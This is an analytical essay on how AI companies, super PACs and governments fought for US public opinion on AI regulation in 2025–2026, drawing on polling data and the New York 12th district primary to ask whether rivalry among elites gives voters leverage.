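# How AI companies, advocates and governments compete for public opinion, and what it says about popular leverage

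## Why companies and governments take policy fights to the public

In 2025 and 2026, American AI companies, their investors, their employees and their critics spent heavily to persuade voters how governments should regulate AI. They disagreed about how much government should demand of frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) and whether Washington or the states should write the rules. By the November 2026 congressional elections, the two largest campaign networks ranked among the year's top single-issue outside groups, according to NDTV Profit's account of the results.

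A company that employs lobbyists can talk directly to the legislators who write a bill. Advertising to the public costs more, and the public may take the other side, so it makes sense only when the public has leverage, the ability to change a decision-maker's conduct by giving or withholding something it needs. Even a widely held opinion gives the public leverage only if it has a channel, a route by which it can help or hurt the decision-maker. Voting is the obvious channel, but customers can also buy elsewhere, staff can resign, and a town can refuse a building permit for a data centre.

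Much of ordinary people's leverage has come from their work, because employers and governments had to bargain with the people who ran their factories and filled their armies. Full automation, in which machines can do nearly all economically and militarily useful work without people, would take most of that leverage away. But elite factions, groups that hold money, office or technology and compete for control of policy, might still want public support against one another. Could people gain influence from that rivalry once nobody needed their labour, and do today's AI contests already show this happening? These contests are an easier test than full automation would be, because Americans still work, pay taxes and vote. If rivalry brings the public little influence even now, it is hard to see why it would bring more later. Any influence the public does gain now could come from the rivalry or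 from the vote.

### Widening a fight and keeping it quiet

In *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* (1957), the American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider gave the classic account of why people bring outsiders into a conflict. He imagined a conflict between Tom and Dick. If Harry joins, the conflict changes no matter what he does, and each new participant changes it again. The winning side therefore has reason to keep others out, because it can know the result in advance if it confines the dispute narrowly enough. The losers have reason to bring others in. When their position becomes intolerable, they "appeal to public authority for relief", and a private dispute becomes public. Schattschneider called narrowing a dispute "privatization" and widening it "socialization".

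Schattschneider's *The Semisovereign People* (1960) took the argument further, claiming that what happens in politics depends on which of a society's many possible conflicts becomes dominant. Widening a fight can therefore fail because people are already paying attention to a bigger one. In the 1957 address, Schattschneider had considered this a greater danger than a direct attack by the other side.

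He offered all this as a way of looking at politics and told his audience that nobody can prove a point of view. His view is hard to apply because both sides of a dispute tend to call themselves the losers, and an observer who labels whoever goes public "the loser" will never find the claim wrong.

*Quiet Politics and Business Power* (Culpepper, 2011) compared how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan govern corporate control, including who may take over a company. Business elites generally got the rules they preferred, according to a review from the same year, *Quiet politics* (2011). Pepper Culpepper, a political scientist at Oxford, attributed this to the usually low salience of these subjects, meaning how much they matter to voters. When salience is low, politicians can leave a question to expert committees that firms help to fill, and hardly anyone objects. But a politician can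 lose office over a high-salience question, and firms' expertise and access then count for less. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) again argued that voters can influence governments only when governments think voters are paying attention. A side with little money gets voters' attention mainly through press coverage.

Culpepper reports several exceptions to this pattern. Danish unions have also gained from quiet bargaining. Swiss businesses lost popular votes on immigration and executive pay but won one on inheritance tax, after their associations argued that the tax would kill small and medium-sized firms. When Britain imposed new rules on its large banks after the financial crisis, the banks stopped defending their common interests and each fought for its own, which gave the government a chance to play them off against one another. AI companies have split in a similar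 way, but much more publicly.

### The competitors

Most of the American campaign money passes through super PACs. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums for or against candidates, but it may not give to candidates or coordinate with their campaigns, as SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025) explains. It must name its donors. The networks also run issue-advocacy nonprofits, which may campaign on policy and generally don't have to name their donors.

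Leading the Future came first, in August 2025. In its launch statement, reprinted in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), the group promised to support "pro-innovation" candidates of both parties and to oppose policies that would constrain AI development or let China get ahead. Its listed supporters included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the search company Perplexity. The group claimed more than $100 million in commitments, but the filings behind Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) showed $50.8 million in receipts, including $12.5 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

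The pro-AI super PAC Leading the Future is modelled on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which spent heavily against sceptical candidates in 2024. Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two heads, had advised Fairshake (Pigman, *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington*, 2026). Leading the Future supports Democrats through a committee named Think Big and Republicans through another named American Mission, and has transferred $10 million to each (Axios, *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, 2026). Its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, runs ads for a single federal rulebook and had an eight-figure budget for its first months (Axios, *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*, 2025). In practice, a single rulebook means preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject.

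Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First a few months later to back candidates who favour stricter rules. It too has an arm for each party, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans, as well as a bipartisan committee, Public First PAC. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, said at the end of June 2026 that it had raised more than $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). The nonprofit has also announced a $15 million project to win over conservatives (Baeza Garcia, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*, 2026).

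Anthropic pledged $20 million to Public First Action on 12 February (Anthropic, 2026) and another $20 million on 21 July (Anthropic, 2026). In the July announcement, Anthropic said that both gifts are solely for public education and policy work, and that the group cannot use them to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office. The February announcement did not mention this limit. Early news reports, including Pigman's, wrongly called the group a super PAC. Citation Needed's *Public First* describes Anthropic as the network's chief funder, but by the group's own figures, the one gift Anthropic had made by the end of June was no more than a quarter of the money raised.

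The restriction on Anthropic's money probably matters less than it appears to, because a nonprofit that can cover its educational work with one donor's gift can send other donors' money to its super PACs. After the first gift, Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calculated that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million from unnamed donors to its super PACs. The article noted that Leading the Future disclosed everyone who gave to its super PACs, though not the donors to Build American AI. Public First Action declined to comment, and its largest disclosed individual donor, the researcher Michael Cohen, called the arrangement "pretty standard". According to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million without the restriction placed on Anthropic's money.

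Guardrails Alliance is a much smaller super PAC. Two Democratic operatives, Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, launched it in June 2026 with about $5 million from technology workers, unions and parents (Constantin 2026, *Guardrails Alliance*). It attacks Leading the Future for its industry money. Its first general-election advertising, worth $1.2 million, opposed two Republicans and a Democrat whom Leading the Future had backed (Curi 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*).

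The safety groups, which warn of severe and even catastrophic harm from AI, overlap with Public First's donors. Transformer's list of named donors to the super PACs includes two Anthropic researchers and others from the San Francisco Bay Area's AI safety community. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in this field, warned about the industry's plans in its AI Safety Newsletter, in *Big Tech Launches $100 Million pro-AI Super PAC*.

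Governments compete as well. The Trump administration favoured light regulation and repeatedly tried to stop states from legislating, but had not succeeded by the time of Pigman's February 2026 report. Common Dreams' *'What Oligarchy Looks Like'* recounted that Trump also ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over "onerous and excessive" AI rules. Dozens of states had introduced hundreds of proposals by then. The split crosses party lines. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, supported a "Citizen Bill of Rights for AI".

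### Who widened the fight, and how far

Leading the Future fits Schattschneider's account only loosely. A well-funded industry with good access to the White House should have preferred a small, private dispute, but it had already lost one. Earlier in 2025, Senator Ted Cruz tried to put preemption into a large budget bill, and opposition from both parties got the provision removed. Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology trade group, offered another explanation in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war in a Manhattan* (Rogelberg, 2026), saying that the network was a response to Anthropic's support for AI legislation. Anthropic also presented its first gift as a response, citing the "vast resources" flowing to the other side.

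The advertisements are better evidence than the stated motives. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported that Leading the Future planned election ads about issues such as economic opportunity and immigration, even if that meant not mentioning AI. Neither Schattschneider nor Culpepper quite describes this hybrid, in which the spending is public but the AI dispute stays private because voters help to settle it while thinking about other issues.

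Public First, by contrast, pressed for AI to become a standard campaign topic, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026), and Anthropic described its second gift as a way to "raise the salience" of the policy debate. The Substack writer danieleth argued in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape* that having two large super PACs on opposite sides would probably raise it. More voters would then choose candidates on the issue, and politicians would have reason to give voters' wishes more weight against donors'. If that is right, the industry network increased public influence over AI policy just by giving reporters a fight to cover. This is the most direct version of the hope that rivalry among elites can empower outsiders, and it depends on whether salience did rise.

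### Whose business the money serves

Critics accuse both networks of presenting commercial interests as public ones. Matthew Stoller of the American Economic Liberties Project, an antimonopoly group, called Leading the Future's plans "what oligarchy looks like". The advocacy group Demand Progress set up a website to show which candidates the network "is buying", according to a statement quoted in Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered With AI Industry's*. The donors have clear financial stakes. Andreessen Horowitz, for example, has billions of dollars in AI start-ups. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, told the Los Angeles Times that the network wants a national framework that creates American jobs, wins the race with China and still protects consumers.

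David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using "fear-mongering" to pursue regulatory capture, which means steering regulation to serve the company it is supposed to restrain. Anthropic replied in its February announcement that effective rules mean more scrutiny of companies like itself, and that transparency requirements should cover only developers of the most powerful models. This is a fair answer to the fear that regulation will crush small competitors, but a weaker one to the suspicion that Anthropic, which has built its reputation on caution, would find strict rules easier to live with than its large rivals would.

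The factions' motives matter less for popular leverage than the narrow choice they offer the public. Factions compete because their interests differ, and a selfish faction may need public support as much as a sincere one. NDTV Profit described both alliances as "unabashed promoters of AI", financed largely with technology money. Neither proposes far less AI, so voters who want that, and not just better-supervised AI, have no alliance to back. Schattschneider called the definition of alternatives "the supreme instrument of power", and the two richest networks hold much of that power here.

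### Four questions for each contest

Judging whether any of this gave the public influence takes more than counting money or election wins. Each contest has to answer the same questions:

1. Who appealed to the public, and had they already lost in private?
2. Was opinion favourable from the start, or did it move?
3. Did a decision-maker change course?
4. Is there a simpler explanation?

The second question separates persuasion from mobilisation. If a majority already agrees with a campaign, the campaign only needs to make politicians notice that majority, which is cheaper than changing minds. Electing a friendly candidate is not enough to meet the third, because the candidate may have held the same views all along. The third question can also miss industry wins, because stopping a federal law is far easier than passing one, as NDTV Profit observed, and the industry can therefore win without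 any official visibly doing anything.

Most claims of influence are hard to prove because public opinion may not have caused the outcome. Kovacevich noted that AI super PACs mostly support incumbents, who overwhelmingly win anyway, and described the spending as partly "sending a signal to other politicians". A legislator who shifts position after such a campaign may be seeking future donations and citing public opinion as a more respectable reason.

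Brockman gave Leading the Future $25 million and planned to give the same again, but backed out in the autumn of 2026 amid protests from OpenAI employees over the network's part in a New York primary. The opinion that counted was largely that of the employees making the appeal. It is hard to rule out the simpler explanation that a worsening public mood had made the network an embarrassment anyway, although Curi's report also ties the withdrawal to pressure from technology workers. If the workers did tip the decision, they could do so because OpenAI depends on researchers who can leave, a dependence that full automation would end.

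## What American voters think of AI and how much it counts in their vote

Americans had grown wary of AI before the 2026 campaign began. In polling by the nonpartisan Pew Research Center, the share who were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% by late 2025, while the share who were more excited fell from 18% to 10%, according to Daily Kos' *Where do people fit into an AI future?* (2025). Campaigners for stricter rules therefore had less need to change people's minds than to convince politicians that worried people would vote on AI.

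Polls separately measure which side people take on an issue (direction) and how much it counts in their vote (salience). In 2026, many pollsters found more voters against AI than for it. Their figures for salience range from 1% to 71%, mostly because they asked about it in different ways.

### Which side voters take

NBC News polled 1,000 registered voters from 27 February to 3 March 2026. Newsmax's *Poll* (2026) reported that 57% said AI's risks outweighed its benefits and 34% said the opposite. AI drew positive feelings from 26% of voters and negative ones from 46%. Only Iran and the Democratic Party rated worse in the poll. Unfamiliarity probably doesn't explain these views, since 56% had used AI in the previous two months.

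In NBC's exit poll in November, two-thirds of voters said that AI would harm society more than help it, NDTV Profit reported. That share is about ten points higher than in March, but differences between the two polls' questions could account for most of the rise. In March, 9% of voters gave neither answer, and without them the share who saw more risk than benefit was 63%. If the exit poll offered only two answers, opinion may have barely moved. The two polls also reached different people, because an exit poll leaves out registered voters who don't vote.

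Polls that repeat a question word for word give better evidence of change. The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, found that the share of Americans "extremely" or "very" concerned about AI's environmental impact rose from 41% in 2025 to 53% in 2026. Democrats accounted for much of the increase (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026, *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*).

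Fox News polled about 1,000 registered voters on AI in November 2025 and again in April 2026. In the first poll, 37% called AI a good thing for society and 50% called it a good thing in day-to-day life (*How do voters feel about AI?*). In the second, 43% had a favourable opinion of AI and 54% an unfavourable one (*Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*). Because the polls asked different questions, the rise from 37% to 43% doesn't show that opinion of AI improved.

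In Fox's April poll, 3% of voters were on neither side, compared with 28% in NBC's poll about six weeks earlier. Fox's positive share was 17 points higher than NBC's, and its negative share was 8 points higher. Voters without firm views may therefore lean towards AI when a pollster presses them, which would give the industry more people to win over than the headline numbers show.

People worry mostly about what AI will do to society. In Fox's April poll, voters said by 63% to 13% that AI hurts privacy and by 56% to 21% that it hurts job creation, but 43% said it made no difference to their own lives. America's competitiveness with other countries was the only thing that more voters thought AI helped than hurt, by 38% to 32%. Leading the Future appeals to this belief with its argument about the race with China.

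### How the parties divide

In NBC's March poll, Republicans were less negative about AI than Democrats or independents, with 33% feeling positive and 33% negative. Democrats were negative by 56% to 20% and independents by 48% to 26%. Among voters aged 18 to 34, negative feelings outweighed positive ones by 44 points, while men over 50 were slightly positive on balance.

Republicans' answers about data centres depend on where the building would go. When the New York Times and Siena University asked 1,503 likely voters in early September about building AI data centres "in the U.S.", 61% were opposed and 34% were in favour. Trump's 2024 voters supported construction by 49% to 47%, according to TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026). But in CBS News's exit poll, which asked about the voter's own community, 62% of Republicans were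 opposed, along with 78% of independents and 87% of Democrats. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) collects these results and many of the others on data centres.

Other national polls also found majorities opposed to having a data centre nearby. Truthout's *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser* (2026) reported that seven in ten people were opposed in a May Gallup poll, and Traders Union's *U.S. voters show resistance to AI data center expansion, Reuters/Ipsos poll finds* put opposition at 57%. The NBC and CBS exit polls both found 76% opposed, but they may not be independent, because American networks have traditionally shared one exit poll.

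Neither party had a clear advantage on AI before the election. NBC's March poll let voters decline to choose a party, and most did. One-third said neither party handled AI well and 24% said the parties were about the same, while 20% chose the Republicans and 19% the Democrats. Bill McInturff, a Republican pollster whose firm helped conduct the poll, called the issue "up for grabs". In Fox's April poll nearly everyone picked a party, and the Democrats led by 51% to 46%, which was within the margin of error. On data centres alone, the Republicans led by 42% to 40% in the September poll.

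After the election, the advocacy group Climate Power announced that Democrats had a 21-point advantage on data centres among voters in battleground areas, based on polling by Hart Research (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center*, 2026). The campaign may well have given Democrats an edge, but these voters had just been through the most heavily contested races, and Climate Power had an interest in the result. When neither party has a clear advantage on an issue, both have a reason to court worried voters, but those voters have no obvious party to reward.

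### Why the salience figures disagree

Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) ranked AI 30th of 40 issues in March, although AI was gaining importance faster than any other issue the firm tracked. A February presentation from Climate Power (2026) contained the same ranking. Blue Rose used a method called maxdiff, in which people typically see a few issues at a time and pick the most and least important, and the pollster ranks all the issues from those choices. Because people can't call every issue important, AI can rank low even with voters who care a good deal about it, if they care more about prices and health care.

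NBC's exit poll asked voters to rate issues one at a time, so they could rate one highly without rating any other lower. Asked how much AI and data centres had counted in their vote for Congress, 23% called them crucial and 33% a major factor, a total of 56%.

The two results are compatible because an issue can matter to most voters and still rank well behind others. In the same exit poll, 90% of voters called government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89% the cost of living, 74% the war in Iran and 73% immigration enforcement.

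Pollsters who asked for a single most important issue got the lowest figures. On the eve of the election, some commentators cited an October poll by NBC in which 3% named AI data centres as the country's most important issue, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). The Republican polling firm Cygnal found afterwards that AI was the "bottom option", at 1%, for what drove people's vote, as its founder Brent Buchanan told a webinar described by Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. The polling firm TrueDot also asked for a top issue in October, while Napolitan News Service (2026) published a rating question from May. The results line up better by type of question than by date:

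| Type of question | Poll | Subject | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced ranking | Blue Rose, March 2026 | AI | 30th of 40 issues | Blue Rose Research |
| One top issue | NBC, October 2026 | AI data centres | 3% | Reason |
| One top issue | TrueDot, 29 October 2026, 1,952 registered voters | Data centres | 3%, 14th of 15 issues | Lundry |
| One top issue | Cygnal, after the election | AI | 1%, last on the list | Mills |
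| Single rating | RMG Research, 5–6 May 2026, 1,000 registered voters | Candidates' views on data centres | 26% very important, 45% somewhat | Napolitan News Service |
| Single rating | NBC exit poll, November 2026 | AI and data centres | 23% crucial, 33% major factor | Lundry |
| Single rating | AP Voter Poll, November 2026 | AI data centres | About 25% crucial | Lundry |

On the rating questions, about a quarter of voters chose the strongest answer in both May and November. The wording varied too much for this to prove that salience stayed the same, but these polls don't show the surge that the jump from "30th of 40" to "56%" seems to imply. Blue Rose's claim that AI was rising faster than any other issue is better evidence of a change because it came from a repeated measure, but it only covers the period up to March. AI could also rise quickly from a very low base and still rank far below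 the top issues.

Some poll questions could not detect concern about AI. When CNN's exit poll asked voters for their top concern, 39% said the economy, 32% democracy and 14% immigration, and the rest said health care, foreign policy or crime, according to TheBlaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026). These six answers add up to 100%, so AI was probably not among the choices. The national exit poll was expected to cover more than 75,000 voters. A sample that large makes chance error small but does not remove any effect of the question's wording.

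TrueDot measured that effect directly by splitting its sample at random. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. Of everyone in that half, 33% reported an influence. OpenAI paid for the survey and had reason to welcome a low number, but that can't easily explain a 24-point gap between two random halves of the same sample. The first wording makes people more likely to say an issue had some influence, as the exit poll's wording did, so the 56% is probably too high.

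NBC's exit-poll item is also hard to interpret because it combines AI with data centres. Lundry and Stanciuc (2026), in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, describe it as covering AI *and* data centres, while Reason describes it as being about AI data centres. If it covers both, a voter worried about chatbots and children gives the same answer as one worried about the electricity bill. The item doesn't cover rules for frontier developers at all if Reason's description is right.

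Most objections to data centres are about something other than AI itself. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports a national survey of 1,000 adults in August in which 28% mentioned harm to the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs, while 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry. Lundry concluded that the election was about people's bills, partly because higher electricity bills were the leading worry in TrueDot's survey, at 23%. But in the August survey, where people answered in their own words, utility costs came up less often than distrust of AI. Opinions of AI and data centres are also somewhat linked. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found in the network's exit poll that people who expected AI to do more harm than good also opposed data centres in their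 community.

AI was a low priority for voters, but when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, they put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug makers. A politician who regulates AI can therefore expect little public resistance, though perhaps not many extra votes. Culpepper expects business to do well under conditions close to these.

### Whether the issue changed votes

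Voters can sincerely call an issue crucial even if it didn't change their vote. A lifelong Democrat who opposes data centres would probably have voted Democratic anyway. In the CBS exit poll, most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area, yet Republicans still voted overwhelmingly for their party's candidates.

In the August survey, people who opposed data centres preferred the Democratic candidate for the House by 48% to 25%. They were also more likely to intend to vote Democratic than other people of similar partisanship, ideology and demographics. The survey report claims only that Republicans' ties to an unpopular industry "may have contributed" to the party's losses, and even this assumes that people's views on data centres came before their choice of party. Trump had loudly championed data centres, so some people could have turned against them because they had already turned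 against him.

Hindustan Times' *Data centres are turning Trump voters into Democrats* describes an analysis that matched almost 150,000 respondents to the weekly Economist/YouGov survey with their nearest data centre. After allowing for demographics, analysts found little difference in voting plans between people near a data centre and everyone else until May. After that, the share planning to vote Democratic rose from 54% to 61% among people within two kilometres of a data centre, but only from 53% to 55% nationwide. About 17% of Trump voters near a data centre said they would now support a Democrat, compared with 6% of his voters elsewhere.

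The timing makes this better evidence than the August correlation, though it still measures how people intend to vote, not how they voted. Data centres also cluster in places such as northern Virginia, where something else could have influenced voters. Few Americans live that close to a data centre, so even a real effect of this size would decide only close races. A reaction to a nearby data centre is also different from a view on how Washington should regulate frontier developers.

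But Democrats who featured data centres in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't, Reason noted, although candidates in difficult races may have been more likely to run such ads. Reason's writer, Christian Britschgi, suggested that Democrats could no longer stand out by opposing data centres because so many other candidates opposed them too.

If he is right, counting changed votes understates the public's influence. Once both candidates in a race have adopted the majority's view, nobody needs to switch sides over it, and the issue will appear in polls to have changed no votes. Evidence of the public's influence then has to come from what the politicians did. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both became more sceptical of data centres as Election Day approached. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic communications adviser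 who spoke at the same webinar as Buchanan, thought they were responding to public resistance, but acknowledged that he hadn't seen either man's internal polling.

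## The New York congressional primary of June 2026

New York's 12th congressional district, in upper and midtown Manhattan, is so Democratic that the party's primary effectively decides who represents it. Jerry Nadler, first elected to Congress in 1992, announced his retirement in September 2025, and about a dozen Democrats entered the race to replace him. Leading the Future spent about $8 million to defeat one of them, Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written an AI safety law. Supporters of stricter AI rules spent more than twice as much to elect him. Bores finished second on 23 June 2026, about four points behind Micah Lasher, a fellow legislator who had co-sponsored the law.

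Kovacevich told Rogelberg that no other race had yet set the two sides of the AI dispute directly against each other. If rivalry between AI donors gives voters more say over AI policy, the effect should be visible in this race.

### How Bores became a target

Bores worked from 2014 to 2019 at Palantir, a data analytics company with large government contracts, and won his seat in the State Assembly in 2022. He turned to AI in 2024 because he thought Washington was unlikely to make AI companies' voluntary safety promises binding, according to *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026). His bill, the RAISE Act, dealt with catastrophic harm, which he defined as more than a hundred deaths or a billion dollars in damage. It would require major developers to run safety checks on their models and publish the results. Bores showed drafts to people in the industry and dropped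 some of the provisions they most disliked, including outside audits. The legislature passed the bill by large margins in June 2025.

On 17 November, Leading the Future named Bores as its first target. Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat in opening shot* (2025) reported that the network's leaders accused him of pushing "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the country. In *Alex Bores* (2026), an article published a week before the vote, Bores wrote that three weeks after naming him the network said it planned to spend $10 million or more. He also wrote that its founders had said publicly that they wanted to "make an example" of him. In its own announcement, the network promised to "aggressively oppose" candidates and policymakers across the country who played political games with American leadership in AI, as quoted in Politico's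 *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*.

The industry had lost in the legislature, but Governor Kathy Hochul had not yet signed the bill. Leading the Future ran its first advertisement against Bores in December, amid rumours that Hochul might weaken the bill. She then signed an amended version, which industry allies described as much reduced. *OpenAI's backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that the network accepted the new version but didn't forgive Bores. The advertisement probably didn't sway Hochul, since the rumours came first and the network spent less than $120,000 on it. The industry had therefore recovered some of its loss in Albany before it spent most of its money in Manhattan. In Schattschneider's account, losers go public to reverse a defeat, but defeating Bores could not repeal a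 law that Hochul had already signed.

### What the advertisements said

The December advertisement claimed that the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules, cost New York jobs and fail to keep people safe. It also linked Bores to effective altruism, a movement that uses data to direct philanthropy. Some of the movement's members think AI could threaten humanity's survival. The advertisement showed Sam Bankman-Fried, a major funder of the movement until his conviction for fraud, in an orange jumpsuit. Vlasto said the aim was to present Bores as an "outlier" on AI.

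The next advertisement, in January, attacked Bores over Palantir's work for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) instead of the bill. It claimed that he had made hundreds of thousands of dollars building and selling technology for the agency. When City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026) appeared, Think Big, the network's committee for Democratic races, had spent $326,000 on the advertisement, nearly three times the cost of the first one. A social media advertisement in February pointed out that Palantir employees were donating to Bores.

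Bores sent Think Big a letter demanding that it stop making false claims. He said he had never worked on the ICE contract and had left the company because of it. City & State noted that his time at Palantir overlapped with the contract and that the controversy over it had begun well before he left. The attack also opened the network to a charge of hypocrisy, because its donor Joe Lonsdale had co-founded Palantir. Vlasto replied that Lonsdale had given to the network's Republican committee, not to Think Big.

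Bores and Carson, his ally at Public First, had expected the network to avoid AI because the public opposed its position on the issue. In NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*, Carson claimed that his side had half as much money but 85% of public sentiment. The network's switch from the RAISE Act to ICE fits their view but doesn't prove it. Federal agents had just killed two people in Minneapolis, and immigration enforcement was leading the news. Vlasto called it a "potent issue" in a Democratic primary. Even if most voters had agreed with the network on AI, it might still have chosen ICE because they cared more about immigration enforcement.

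The advertisements from June are stronger evidence that the AI industry thought the public disliked it. Izaguirre (2026) reports in *A Kennedy, Kellyanne Conway’s ex-husband and a former Palantir data scientist* that Think Big ran one during a televised debate that month, claiming that corporate interests had "bought and sold" Bores. Vlasto had likewise complained that Anthropic, its investors and the groups it funded were spending millions to send Bores to Congress. An industry network would be unlikely to make this argument if it thought voters welcomed AI money in politics.

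Bores's supporters didn't talk much about the contents of the law either. Public First's first advertisement for him said that "right-wing billionaires" were trying to buy the seat. Another, which ran during the June debate, had a robotic voice introduce itself as an AI super PAC that Trump's biggest donors had created to destroy Bores. A third praised him as a champion of the working class. Both networks apparently believed that Manhattan Democrats resented rich donors. Neither relied on AI safety alone to win votes, which made sense given how low the issue ranked among voters' concerns.

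### How much each side spent

Press reports gave different figures for the support Bores received because they counted different groups on different dates. A week before the vote, Brown and colleagues reported that groups partly funded by Anthropic had spent more than $10 million, including more than $6 million that Public First spent through one subsidiary. After the vote, Politico put spending by Public First's whole network at roughly $12 million, and NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* put it at roughly $13 million. The totals of $18 million and $19 million also include groups outside the Public First network, such as a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, an investor in Anthropic.

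| Spender | Purpose | Amount | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, through Think Big | Against Bores | About $8 million | Politico |
| Public First's network | For Bores | About $12 million to $13 million | Politico, NOTUS |
| Chris Larsen | For Bores | About $3.5 million pledged | Brown and colleagues |
| All AI-linked groups for Bores, including Public First and Larsen | For Bores | About $18 million to $19 million | Politico, Rogelberg |
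| Super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg | For Lasher | $10 million | NOTUS |

If Larsen spent what he had pledged, other groups provided between $1.5 million and $3.5 million. Headlines called the race a $27 million war between OpenAI and Anthropic, a figure that combines the $19 million for Bores with the $8 million against him. They oversimplified who was paying, since the OpenAI money came from Brockman personally and Anthropic says its gifts weren't for elections.

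Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York, wasn't part of the AI dispute, but leaving him out makes the spending look more lopsided than it was. His $10 million for Lasher and the $8 million against Bores total about $18 million, close to the total for Bores. Some of the attacks on Bores may have helped other candidates, but Lasher had the most to gain from them.

The cost per vote can be roughly estimated from a remark by Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, a group that favours regulation. He said that Bores had come within "a few thousand votes" of the seat. If he meant 3,000 to 5,000, a four-point gap implies that about 75,000 to 125,000 people voted, 26,000 to 44,000 of them for Bores. The AI-linked groups on his side therefore spent about $400 to $700 for each vote he received, and Bloomberg's super PAC spent about $200 to $350 for each of Lasher's. These averages don't show what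 the money achieved, since many of these people would have voted the same way without seeing any advertisements.

### Why Bores came second

Lasher won 39% of the vote and Bores 35%, according to City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan*. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, got 11%, the public health researcher Nina Schwalbe 7% and George Conway, a lawyer known for his attacks on Trump, 6%.

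Leading the Future's advertisements could have decided the race. They only had to move a little over 2% of voters from Bores to Lasher, which is plausible for $8 million of advertising. But in a field this large, any one candidate was more likely to lose than to win. Months earlier, a person familiar with AI political spending had said that the network could "defeat one of eight candidates and call it a victory". The network didn't claim a victory, and its election-night statement didn't mention Bores. Calvin took this to mean that the network knew it hadn't caused Bores's defeat, but it may also have seen no reason to celebrate Lasher's win, since Lasher supported the RAISE Act too.

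The attack also brought Bores money and attention. Larsen said he had joined the race as a direct result of what he called OpenAI's threats to make examples of candidates. Public First's founders had created their network to oppose Leading the Future. Bores might have received some of this support anyway as the author of the RAISE Act, but probably not $18 million. On the day Leading the Future named him, The Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group, applauded him for becoming its first target. Bores told an audience that he simply forwarded Leading the Future's threats to his constituents.

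Calvin went further in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, saying that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and that the backlash brought him close to winning. He didn't cite a particular poll. Even if he was right, single digits would have been normal for a little-known candidate in a crowded field two months after the seat opened up, so Bores's later rise doesn't prove that the backlash caused it. Bores did finish well ahead of Schlossberg and Conway, who were far more famous at the start. Izaguirre, reporting on the June debate, also thought the spending seemed to have helped Bores more than it hurt him.

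The attack could have raised Bores's support by rallying voters who disliked AI donors, or by rallying rival donors who then bought enough advertising to make him known. Larsen's stated reasons are direct evidence that donors responded, but the evidence that voters did is only circumstantial. If most of the effect came through donors, Bores owed his rise more to another elite faction's money than to public anger.

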